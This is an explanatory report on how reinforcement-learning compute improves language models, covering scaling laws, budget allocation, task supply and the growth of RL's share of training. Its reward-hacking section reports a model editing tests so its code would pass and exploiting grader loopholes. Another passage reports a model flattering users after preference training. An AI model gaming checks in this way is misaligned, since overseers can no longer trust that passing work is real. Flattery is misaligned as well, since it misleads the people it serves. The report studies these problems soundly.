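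The evidence so far suggests that short RL runs on small open models work mainly through selection. The evidence is weaker for the much longer runs at leading companies. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also notes that pass rates at a large N are an imperfect measure of what a base model can do. Better selection can still be very useful. If a base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a user has to generate a thousand answers and then recognise the right one. If RL makes that success reliable, it saves nearly all of this inference compute and removes the need for a checker.

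### Effects outside the training tasks

Pretraining improves a model on thousands of subjects that nobody specifically targeted. Ord suspects that RL will deepen the skills developers train and do much less for the rest. Earlier RL systems had this weakness. Training a DeepMind agent on one Atari game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another.

The results with language models are more mixed. Shao and colleagues trained their model on questions from two English datasets, and it improved on every benchmark they reported, all of them in mathematics and some in Chinese. Cheng and colleagues tested a wider range of fields and found gains in some and losses in others. On many tasks outside mathematics, the Qwen and Gemma models' scores moved in opposite directions after RL on the same problems. Adding programming problems to the training helped with programming but not with every task.

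Fine-tuning on worked solutions generally caused more forgetting than RL did. After fine-tuning, Gemma scored lower on every task outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues argue that RL causes less forgetting because it reinforces every strategy that earns the reward and otherwise keeps the base model's preferences, while fine-tuning reinforces only the strategy in the example. There were exceptions, such as the fine-tuned Qwen model beating both RL-trained versions on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

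Patel suggests why success at trained tasks may not carry over to others. If a quick, problem-specific trick passes the test, the model will sample it often and RL will reinforce it. A more general habit, such as stepping back to consider the best approach, may appear too rarely in the rollouts to be reinforced. This could be why models that excel in programming competitions still leave foreseeable bugs in real software. A developer can add more kinds of tasks, but only if it can also build graders for them. For tasks it can't grade, a larger pretraining run looks like the safer way to improve a model.

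### Starting RL at different points in pretraining

The most direct way to measure how much RL depends on the base model is to start RL from several checkpoints of the same pretraining run. Bansal and colleagues did this with a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. Starting from the checkpoint at 4 billion pretraining tokens, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% in the best of four runs. From checkpoints before about 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a lot while others that differed only in their random seed did not improve at all. From later checkpoints, the results were stable, and RL alone matched the standard sequence of fine-tuning followed by RL.

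The result was different on the harder competition problems of the MATH benchmark, where RL added 5 to 10 percentage points at each stage but never caught up with fine-tuning on worked solutions. This matches the prediction of the information argument that when a model rarely succeeds, it learns more from correct solutions than from its own failures.

Bansal and colleagues also found that RL straight after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after fine-tuning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that the fine-tuning data already contained solutions to the same questions, leaving little for RL to add. This can't fully explain the dispute over coverage, because Yue and colleagues saw coverage shrink even when RL started from a base model.

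Shen and colleagues measured the dependence more precisely, with 36 combinations of pretraining and RL in chess. Ranking the models by pretraining loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by pass@1 after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest. More RL therefore did not help weaker base models catch up. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Both patterns also appeared when the team trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and started RL at different points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

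By the definition given earlier, pretraining and RL were complements in these experiments, but extra compute should not always go to pretraining first. For the chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of total compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A formula fitted to all the runs gave a best share of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one.

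These shares are for pass@1. For pass@16, additional pretraining often helped more than additional RL. The exact shares may also not apply to leading models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated training compute is about 27,000 times the largest budget that Shen and colleagues modelled. But it is likely still true for those models that RL deserves a larger share as budgets grow, and that the quality of the base model largely determines what that share can achieve.

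## How performance rises with reinforcement learning compute

Before committing more compute to RL, a developer needs to predict what a longer run would achieve. Since 2025, researchers have made these predictions with two simple laws. One is an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, and the other is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The two nearly match over the range that most experiments cover, but their forecasts differ widely for much larger runs.

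### The S-shaped law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, related a model's pass rate R to the RL compute C behind it:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. In the team's standard run, A was 0.61, B was 1.92 and C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). On this curve, the model makes 90% of its gain in about 8,000 GPU-hours and 99% in about 28,000.

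The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Another 1,000 problems were kept for testing. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve. The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because scores follow the curve less closely then.

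The team first tested design choices one at a time in runs of up to about 4,000 GPU-hours. It combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to see which still mattered.

### What moved the ceiling

In the first round of tests, several technical details changed the ceiling A, including numerical precision. The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that train on them run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The ceiling also depended on the loss, the formula that turns advantages into parameter changes. Two newer formulas reached ceilings well above that of the formula used in DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. Other choices, such as how the program scales the advantages, mostly changed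 how fast the model approached its ceiling.

When the team reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, the ceilings stayed within about 0.02 of each other, the margin of error it had estimated from three identical runs. The versions differed mainly in efficiency. Returning to DAPO's loss, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. This suggests that several of the choices fix the same weakness, so a sound recipe can omit any one of them.

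Larger batches, longer rollouts and a larger model did still raise the ceiling:

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, batches of 768 rollouts, about 14,000 tokens per rollout at most | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batches of 2,048 rollouts | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

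With larger batches or longer rollouts, the model needed more than four times as much compute to reach the midpoint, so a developer who compared settings only in short runs would reject both. Longer rollouts also let the model reason for longer, so part of their benefit may come from inference compute, which matters for Ord's comparison of RL with inference scaling.

The most direct evidence on substitution comes from Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, which overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. A stronger base model can evidently save a lot of RL compute, although Scout differs from the smaller model in more than size. Shen and colleagues saw the same link in their chess experiments, where the models differed only in pretraining. They could estimate ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter model, where a lower pretraining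 loss predicted a higher ceiling.

### How well early training predicted later training

Khatri and colleagues tested the S-curve on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Fitted to the first 50,000, it predicted a pass rate ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual shape for pretraining, fitted to the same points predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's predicted ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

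This is a good result, but the test was easier than the size of the run suggests, because the prediction covered only the last, flat part of the curve. By the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second half of the run took it to 98%. The forecast for Scout also covered only the flat part, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, or about 90% to 98% of the gain. A forecast made on the steep part of the curve would be more useful to a developer and much harder to get right.

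The law also applies only to runs that remain stable. A recipe similar to DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit before the model had finished. Khatri and colleagues found that training with batches of 768 rollouts usually broke down once 10% to 15% of rollouts were cut off.

### The log-linear law

Most RL runs end before a ceiling is visible. For these, researchers often use a simpler law:

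R(C) = R₀ + B log(C / C_ref)

Here B is the slope of a straight line, and C_ref is the compute at which that line passes through the starting score R₀. The size of B is unrelated to that of the exponent in the S-shaped law. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Shen and colleagues used this law for their chess models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same pattern for the company's reasoning model, Muse Spark, whose pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks both grew with the logarithm of the number of RL steps.

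The straight line is an approximation to the middle of the S-curve. If q is the share of the total gain that the model has already made, the slope of the S-curve against the natural logarithm of compute is:

slope = (A − R₀) × B × q × (1 − q)

The product q(1 − q) is 0.25 at the halfway point and still 0.21 when the model has made 30% or 70% of its gain. The curve is almost straight between those two points. The slope then falls quickly, to about a third of its peak when q reaches 90%.

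Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to the same runs of the Qwen3-14B model. One run combined mathematics and programming problems, and one of the tests was the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The model started at 14.3%. The fitted S-curve has A = 0.466, B = 1.56 and C_mid = 830 GPU-hours. The fitted line has a slope of 0.0952 and C_ref = 160 GPU-hours. At 4,200 GPU-hours, near the end of the fitted range, they give:

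S-curve: 0.143 + 0.323 / (1 + (830 / 4,200)^1.56) = 0.44

Line: 0.143 + 0.0952 × ln(4,200 / 160) = 0.45

The same calculation for other amounts of compute shows where they part:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | S-shaped law | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 38% |
| 4,200 | 44% | 45% |
| 8,400 | 46% | 52% |
| 42,000 | 47% | 67% |

At ten times the measured compute, the forecasts differ by 20 points. The S-curve predicts almost no gain from the extra 38,000 GPU-hours, while the line predicts the same gain as from the previous tenfold increase. The line must eventually stop matching actual performance, since it passes 100% at about 1.3 million GPU-hours, but the fit doesn't show when.

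Cheng and colleagues extended their runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting to see which law held up. The run with mathematics and programming flattened, as the S-curve predicted, while a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The two runs used the same base model and differed by only 5,000 programming problems among more than 50,000 problems, so there was no obvious way to choose the right law in advance. Forecasts up to twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and for the average across benchmarks, but less reliable for programming and planning.

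Their theory of strategy selection explains why both laws fit. In a simplified case with one training problem, both approximate how RL raises the probability of choosing a strategy that works. The error stays below 1% while that probability changes by up to 30 percentage points. The theory doesn't guarantee this accuracy over a wider range, so a good fit to one part of a run is weak evidence about the results of a much longer run.

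### How to spend an RL budget

The return on RL also depends on how a developer spends the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, split the budget into three factors:

total rollouts = tasks per batch × rollouts per task × number of updates

With a million rollouts and 32 tasks per batch, a developer could make about 3,900 updates at 8 rollouts per task, or 61 updates at 512. To find the best way to divide the rollouts, the team used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

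With small compute budgets, few rollouts per task and frequent updates worked best. As the budget grew, the best number of rollouts per task rose and then levelled off. For problems that the model initially solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, the plateau was at 512, and 2,048 did no better. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found that small groups of rollouts needed less compute early in training.

In theory, a model learning a single problem should do better with more updates than with more rollouts. But an update that helps with one problem can harm another, and Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that using more rollouts per problem made progress more even across problems. The best number of rollouts was lower on harder problems, which the model solved in at most about 6% of attempts, because much of the extra sampling went to problems that the model never solved.

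The number of tasks per batch mattered less than the number of rollouts per task, as long as training stayed stable. On the easier problems, changing the number of tasks moved the test score by 1.9%, while changing the number of rollouts moved it by 9.2%. On the hard problems, the effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%. Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect when they traded tasks for rollouts within a fixed batch, but they tried only 8 to 32 rollouts per task.

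Graders can also use part of the RL compute budget, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, a 2026 paper on dividing that budget, counts the compute they use. Checking only the final answer takes little compute but gives the model little feedback, whereas a learned grader that scores intermediate steps gives more feedback but needs its own inference compute.

Model size is harder to study, because a language model's size is fixed before RL begins. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues avoided this problem in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) by training agents from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. With ten times the compute, the best model was about 2.7 times as large and trained on about 3.7 times as much experience. These agents had no pretraining, so the figures are little guide to how large a language model should be. They do show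 that a developer free to choose the model's size would increase it along with the RL budget.

The same experiments show how much a law depends on the measure of performance. Zheng and colleagues compared agents by Elo rating, which they calculated from how often one agent outscored another in the same game. Elo rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and each tenfold increase produced an agent that beat its predecessor in almost 80% of games. Forecasts from small runs were fairly accurate at 100 times the compute, although both agents finished about 80 Elo points below the forecast. Forecasts of the average game score were much less accurate. In Craftax, the best model size shrank for a while as agents gave up fighting enemies and learned to enter a dungeon. Zheng and colleagues therefore doubt that one law fits every environment.

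### What a ceiling implies

The ceiling A is specific to a particular model, set of tasks and training recipe. In the ScaleRL study, more RL compute meant more passes through the same problems, roughly ten in a run of 16,000 GPU-hours. The recipe dropped any problem the model had learned to solve in at least 90% of attempts, and the model learned nothing from problems it never solved. Each further pass should therefore improve the model less, which would flatten the curve somewhat.

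So a ceiling implies that more compute on the same tasks will soon stop raising the score, but not that the model has reached the limit of its abilities. When Qwen3-14B was trained with RL on mathematics alone, its fitted ceiling on the 2024 AIME was 36%. Adding the 5,000 programming problems raised the ceiling to 47% and the measured score after 200 steps from 33% to 46%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on worked solutions from a larger model, and it scored 63%, well above both ceilings, so a network of this size can clearly do better than it did after RL on those tasks.

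A fitted ceiling can also be an artefact of how the curve is fitted. For the combined run on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, Cheng, Huang and colleagues got two ceilings from the same scores: 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. On another benchmark, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed.

Adding new tasks starts a new curve, so a developer who keeps supplying harder ones could keep improving a model long after each set has stopped helping. Using a larger set also helps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that 512 rollouts per task was a useful way to spend compute with 6,000 problems, but led to overfitting and lower test scores with 500. The same gain may take more compute on harder tasks, because they begin at lower pass rates and usually need longer rollouts. Difficulty also has to suit the model.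 Training only on problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts made it much worse at easier ones, and mixing in easier problems largely prevented this.

### Comparison with pretraining

Near its ceiling, the S-curve behaves like the power laws of pretraining, with the remaining gap shrinking in proportion to C^(−B), but its exponent is much larger. With B between 1.65 and 1.92, as in the ScaleRL runs, ten times the compute removes about 98% of the remaining gap. In Kaplan and colleagues' law, ten times the compute removes 11% of the loss. On a fixed set of tasks, most of the benefit of RL therefore comes within one or two orders of magnitude of compute, whereas pretraining gives a small improvement with each order of magnitude and has continued to do so over many more of them.

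The comparison is somewhat unfair to RL. Pass rates and loss are different measures, and benchmark scores also follow an S-curve as pretraining compute grows. More importantly, Kaplan and colleagues' law applies when model size and data both grow with the budget. The ScaleRL curves hold the model and the tasks fixed, so they resemble the curve for a small model pretrained repeatedly on the same text. A fairer test would enlarge the model, the task set and the RL budget together, which Khatri and colleagues leave to future work.

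### From open models to frontier runs

Some evidence suggests that the general pattern holds for larger models. Scout followed the same S-shape as the smaller model and was more stable, with fewer than 2% of its rollouts cut off. The ScaleRL study is also large by the standards of early reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, on older chips, for R1-Zero, a sibling of R1 trained with RL alone. That was 3.75% of the pretraining compute.

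The numbers from the open studies are unlikely to hold for leading companies' models. The studies mostly used mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, while the companies also train models on long tasks that involve many actions. Researchers have also tested their forecasts only over much smaller increases in compute than the companies make. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and over that range the two laws' predictions can differ by 20 points.

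Leading developers rarely publish RL curves, but Meta did for Muse Spark. The model improved smoothly on tasks outside its training set too, and the rise in pass@16 suggests that RL was not narrowing the range of problems it could solve, at least within 16 attempts. But Meta didn't report the slope or the amount of compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the straight line is the middle of an S-curve. Meta also plotted performance against training steps, which can make RL appear to need less compute than it does. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' runs, rollouts grew longer during training, and the fitted slopes imply that ten times as many steps took about 25 times as many GPU-hours.

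## What limits the growth of reinforcement learning

RL started as a small share of training compute, so its early growth added little to the total. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1, growing RL 100-fold raises the total from 101 units to 200, roughly doubling it. Growing RL 100-fold again raises the total to 10,100 units, about 50 times the previous total.

The second 100-fold increase in RL compute also takes much longer than the first. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and apparently trained it with ten times the RL compute. At that pace, the first 100-fold increase takes eight months. Once RL makes up most of the training run, it can grow only as fast as total training compute. If that total grows fourfold a year, the second 100-fold increase takes 3.3 years.

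### A forecast that RL would catch up by 2026

OpenAI showed a graph that plotted AIME scores against training compute, with o3 at ten times o1's level. In a May 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Josh You concluded that the graph measured RL compute, not total compute, because an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute already scored about 25%. A model with so little total training compute would probably have solved almost nothing.

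Josh You used DeepSeek-R1 to gauge the absolute scale of RL compute. Its RL stage took an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP and generated about 2 trillion tokens. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 170 times as much. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months while the largest runs grow fourfold a year, RL closes a 170-fold gap in about 11 months. Josh You assumed that each tenfold increase would take three to five months and expected RL to catch up with the largest runs by 2026. Growth in RL compute would then drop to about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

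It was uncertain how much compute RL used at first, because a good reasoning model does not need a large RL stage of its own. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning both scored well after RL stages that used less than 1% and less than 0.01% of their pretraining compute, respectively. But they had first learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, so other companies had already done much of the RL they benefited from. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company still spent little on RL and that companies were racing to raise the amount to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

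### RL's share in later models

Few developers have published the figures needed to check the forecast. The table separates what companies have stated from what outsiders have estimated.

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 20% | outside estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | under 1% | outside estimate from Nvidia's chip-hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 10% to 100% | outside range; the top figure comes from a company slide |
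| Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | 1% to 100%, counting all added training | outside estimate |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | over 100% | company statement |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | undisclosed, but under 10²⁶ FLOP for all training | company statement |

Composer 1.5 is a coding model from Cursor, which makes programming tools. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, Cursor increased RL 20-fold on an unchanged base model and used more compute for RL than for pretraining that model. That ratio is easier to reach when the base model took little compute to pretrain, so Composer is weak evidence about the largest models.

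Outsiders have to infer the share of OpenAI's training compute that goes to RL. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model, which would mean that 18 months of progress came from later stages of training. If o1's RL stage used 20% of GPT-4o's training compute, the most that Epoch AI thought likely, then o3's stage, at ten times the size, would have used twice as much compute as GPT-4o's whole training. If o1's stage used 2%, o3's would have used only a fifth as much as GPT-4o's training. So OpenAI could have reached You's crossover as early as April 2025 or well after that.

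Anthropic complicated the forecast in December 2026 by disclosing that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points to a clarification that this includes RL. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the wording allows for the Mythos and Fable models having used more. For most of the others, RL used less compute than the largest whole training runs of early 2025, although it could still have made up a large share of a smaller total.

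Other figures from Anthropic suggest that much of the improvement came after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not depend on RL, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149. Kaplan attributes the low compute totals to better algorithms, so not all of these gains reflect more RL compute.

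RL can be expensive even if its FLOP total is small. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5% to 20%. On the H800 chips in their calculation, at $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million at 30% of peak speed and $560 million at 10%. A Claude model below the threshold could therefore have had an RL stage as expensive as Amodei predicted.

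You was probably right that RL's fastest growth could not last beyond 2026, but the public evidence does not show when, or whether, each company reached the crossover. The slowdown he thought might follow had not appeared by mid-2026, when the best ECI scores were still following the trend that began with the first reasoning models. One reason may be that RL has improved. In a reply to Toby Ord, Epoch AI argues that developers have probably made RL considerably more compute-efficient since o1 and o3, but cautions that there is little data on RL scaling.

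### The supply of tasks

More compute helps only if there are suitable tasks to use it on. An RL environment is the setting in which the model acts, such as a copy of a code repository, a simulated spreadsheet or a clone of a booking website. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers about the market for these environments, and several said its main bottleneck was creating good tasks in large numbers.

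Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed on a task in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one. Successful training therefore creates a need for harder tasks, which are also harder to write.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A simple website clone costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

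These prices make more sense next to the compute each task uses. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each and valued the tokens at the $15 per million that xAI charged for Grok 4's output:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task in each run

Using the task in five runs takes $2,400 of compute. Mechanize argues that saving money on the task itself would then waste most of this compute. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if developers believe this, but its arithmetic is sound given its assumptions. At $2,400 per task, $1 billion of RL compute uses about 420,000 tasks, which would cost between $83 million and $830 million to buy. Because xAI's price includes a profit margin, a developer's own compute costs less than this, and tasks make up a larger share of the total cost.

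Leading developers can afford such sums. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026. Quality control is the harder problem. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy but managing them and checking their work is not, and a researcher worried about contractors who use a language model to do the work.

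The market has nonetheless grown quickly. Mercor, which recruits experts to write and grade tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from model developers (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About two thirds of its revenue goes to the experts. Some lawyers can earn $400 an hour for such work (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*), so $2,000 for a task would cover five hours of a lawyer's time. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

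Data buyers have also become more careful. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data suppliers, describes developers that now test whether purchased data improves a model and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

Having models write the environments could ease the shortage. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* assumes that hand-built environments cannot meet the demand. But Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu expect automatically generated tasks to be less varied and to give weaker rewards, and a researcher quoted by Barber and Denain complained that people already use AI to produce buggy website clones that are useless for training. A more modest approach is to use compute to find the best existing tasks. According to Patel and Kourabi's SemiAnalysis report *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team needed fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs for one RL stage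 of Qwen3. The questions had to be varied, new to the model, and hard but not too hard. Finding such questions can take extensive filtering and repeated runs of the model.

### Tasks without an automatic check

AI developers cannot automatically check whether a legal brief is persuasive. Even in programming, some solutions that pass the tests are much better designed than others. Unless developers can reward the better designs, extra RL compute won't improve the design of a model's code.

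Developers' main solution is to have another model grade the rollouts against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains. Patel and Kourabi report that OpenAI trained its research agent, Deep Research, partly on tasks with known answers and partly on tasks that a model graded this way. OpenAI also had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect discusses other sources of reward, such as rubrics derived from search results and code changes that programmers made in real projects. A stronger reasoning model also applies a rubric better, so progress in RL can improve the graders for the next round.

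Rubrics shift the shortage of experts to another part of the process. The larger worry is that the model learns to satisfy the grader's taste. Patel and Kourabi say one version of GPT-4o flattered its users partly because of RL on user preference data. It is still unclear how much rubrics can improve models at subjective work. The early reasoning models improved very little at creative fiction, and most of the evidence since then is anecdotal.

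### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model satisfies the grader without doing the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes edited tests instead of fixing its code to pass them. On tasks drawn from real code repositories, a model may find the solution in later versions of the same project.

RL amplifies flaws in the grader because it reinforces whatever earns the reward. Suppose a model solves a task as intended in 1% of rollouts and exploits a loophole in 5%. If the grader scores both the same, five out of six rewarded rollouts use the loophole, and each update makes it more common. On a harder task, where the model finds the intended solution in only 0.1% of rollouts and the loophole rate is still 5%, the loophole accounts for 50 of every 51 rewards. Graders therefore need to improve as tasks get harder, or the additional compute mostly trains the model to exploit loopholes.

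Good graders are hard to write, even for well-studied tasks. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, and that an audit of 138 of its tasks found serious problems in 59.4%. The audited tasks may not have been typical, but many RL tasks receive far less scrutiny than a famous benchmark.

Patel and Kourabi report that Anthropic substantially reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying the rewards and monitoring training. Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that models had begun to hack less, but still ranked resistance to hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said each grader needed "many many iterations" of checking. Reward hacking therefore limits RL mainly by making every usable task more expensive to produce.

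### Long tasks and slow updates

A model cannot learn from a rollout until it receives the reward, so longer tasks allow fewer updates in the same time. If every update waits for its rollouts, a 90-day training run has time for 2,160 updates with one-hour rollouts, 90 with one-day rollouts and 3 with month-long rollouts. Even the small experiments with Qwen3-14B described earlier used 200 updates. More chips do not help here, because they can run more rollouts in parallel but cannot finish any single rollout much sooner.

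Erdil and colleagues estimated that the average attempt, or rollout, takes about 20,000 tokens on a SWE-bench Verified task and around 100,000 on newer training tasks, and they expected rollouts to become five times as long within a year. At 100 tokens per second, a 500,000-token rollout takes 1.4 hours, not counting time spent waiting for tools. Tasks in which a model operates a computer often take several hours, and Patel and Kourabi note that the model may also run into website defences against bots. Most environments run on separate servers without AI chips, which adds delays and more ways for a rollout to fail.

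Rollouts also use more compute as they get longer. If rollout length rises in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of the number of updates. Using 100 times as much compute then allows only ten times as many updates.

Asynchronous training, which overlaps rollouts with updates, keeps the chips busy, but developers must still wait a week to train on the outcome of a week-long rollout. They can get feedback sooner by rewarding intermediate steps, if they can grade those steps reliably.

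A more promising possibility is that models do not need to train on tasks as long as the ones they will perform. A reader of a Redwood Research blog post asked whether a model would need month-long training tasks, which would be enormously expensive, to do a month's work. The evidence so far suggests it may not. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models keep improving when they use more compute on a task than they ever did in training. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and thinks AI companies are still learning how to achieve it. If compute extrapolation keeps improving, slow rollouts will matter much less.

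### Research overhead

Before the final RL run, a developer also has to pay for experiments to find out which tasks, rewards and training settings work, and many of those experiments produce nothing useful. You listed this cost among the reasons RL might not scale as far as expected.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. At the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These figures cover all kinds of training and research, not just RL. The largest run in the ScaleRL study took less than a quarter of the study's GPU-hours, which gives a rough idea of the share for RL alone.

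Overhead need not slow the growth of RL. If a company always spends nine dollars on research for every dollar on the final run, the run gets only a tenth of the budget but can still grow as fast as the budget. Overhead slows growth only if experiments take up a larger share of the budget, for example because small runs no longer predict the results of large ones. Forecasts from short runs, such as those of Khatri and colleagues, are meant to prevent this. Companies that follow the leaders can also skip some experiments, which may explain why the final run made up a higher share of MiniMax's spending.

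For groups outside the largest companies, the amount of resources required matters more than how fast it grows. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, compares the rising resource needs of complete, frontier-level post-training (everything after pretraining) with the state of pretraining at the start of 2023. He thinks these needs can be met with enough money and commitment.

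### How much room researchers saw in 2026

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence would not have transformed the world by 2036. None of them said that RL would run out of compute.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that models might become extremely good at every task people put into a training environment and still do poorly in the real world. He considered this unlikely, because RL already improves models somewhat on tasks outside their training. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expected weak judgement and unreliable self-checking to keep holding models back. He said that each new model impresses people, then begins to seem dumb after a month or so. Charlie O'Neill,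 head of model training at Baseten, questioned whether the current combination of the Transformer and RL is close to the best possible learner. If it isn't, further progress may need inventions that today's models cannot come up with.

Despite these doubts, all three were optimistic about the near future. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary of the conversation, reports that they found it credible that AI researchers would become ten times as productive within two years. Schulman thought AI might surpass the best human experts at all computer-based intellectual work in three or four years. O'Neill said that a model's pass rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, and that many such jumps, together with gains that carry over to longer tasks, add up to steady progress.

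Others disagree about how much of that progress more RL compute can deliver. In June 2025, Patel and Kourabi suggested that RL could be the last new method needed before artificial general intelligence. A month earlier, Josh You saw room for further growth but thought an increase of many orders of magnitude unlikely. Ord is more pessimistic and expects RL to keep yielding little for its compute.

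Millidge also said that training the same base model indefinitely brings smaller and smaller gains, and that this is why developers eventually pretrain a new one. A possible reason, according to O'Neill, is that RL changes a model's parameters only slightly, which protects what the model already knows but limits how much new knowledge RL can add.

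## How performance rises with inference compute

A developer can also get better answers from a model without changing its parameters, by using more compute when the model works on a question. Unlike training compute, this extra compute can be limited to the questions that need it.

### Ways to spend more compute on one question

The simplest way to use more inference compute is a longer chain of thought, in which the model works through more steps, checks them and sometimes starts over. The model can also make many separate attempts, and a vote, a checking program or another model then picks the answer. In guided search, a grader scores unfinished solutions and the system continues only the promising ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) classifies methods into the same three groups.

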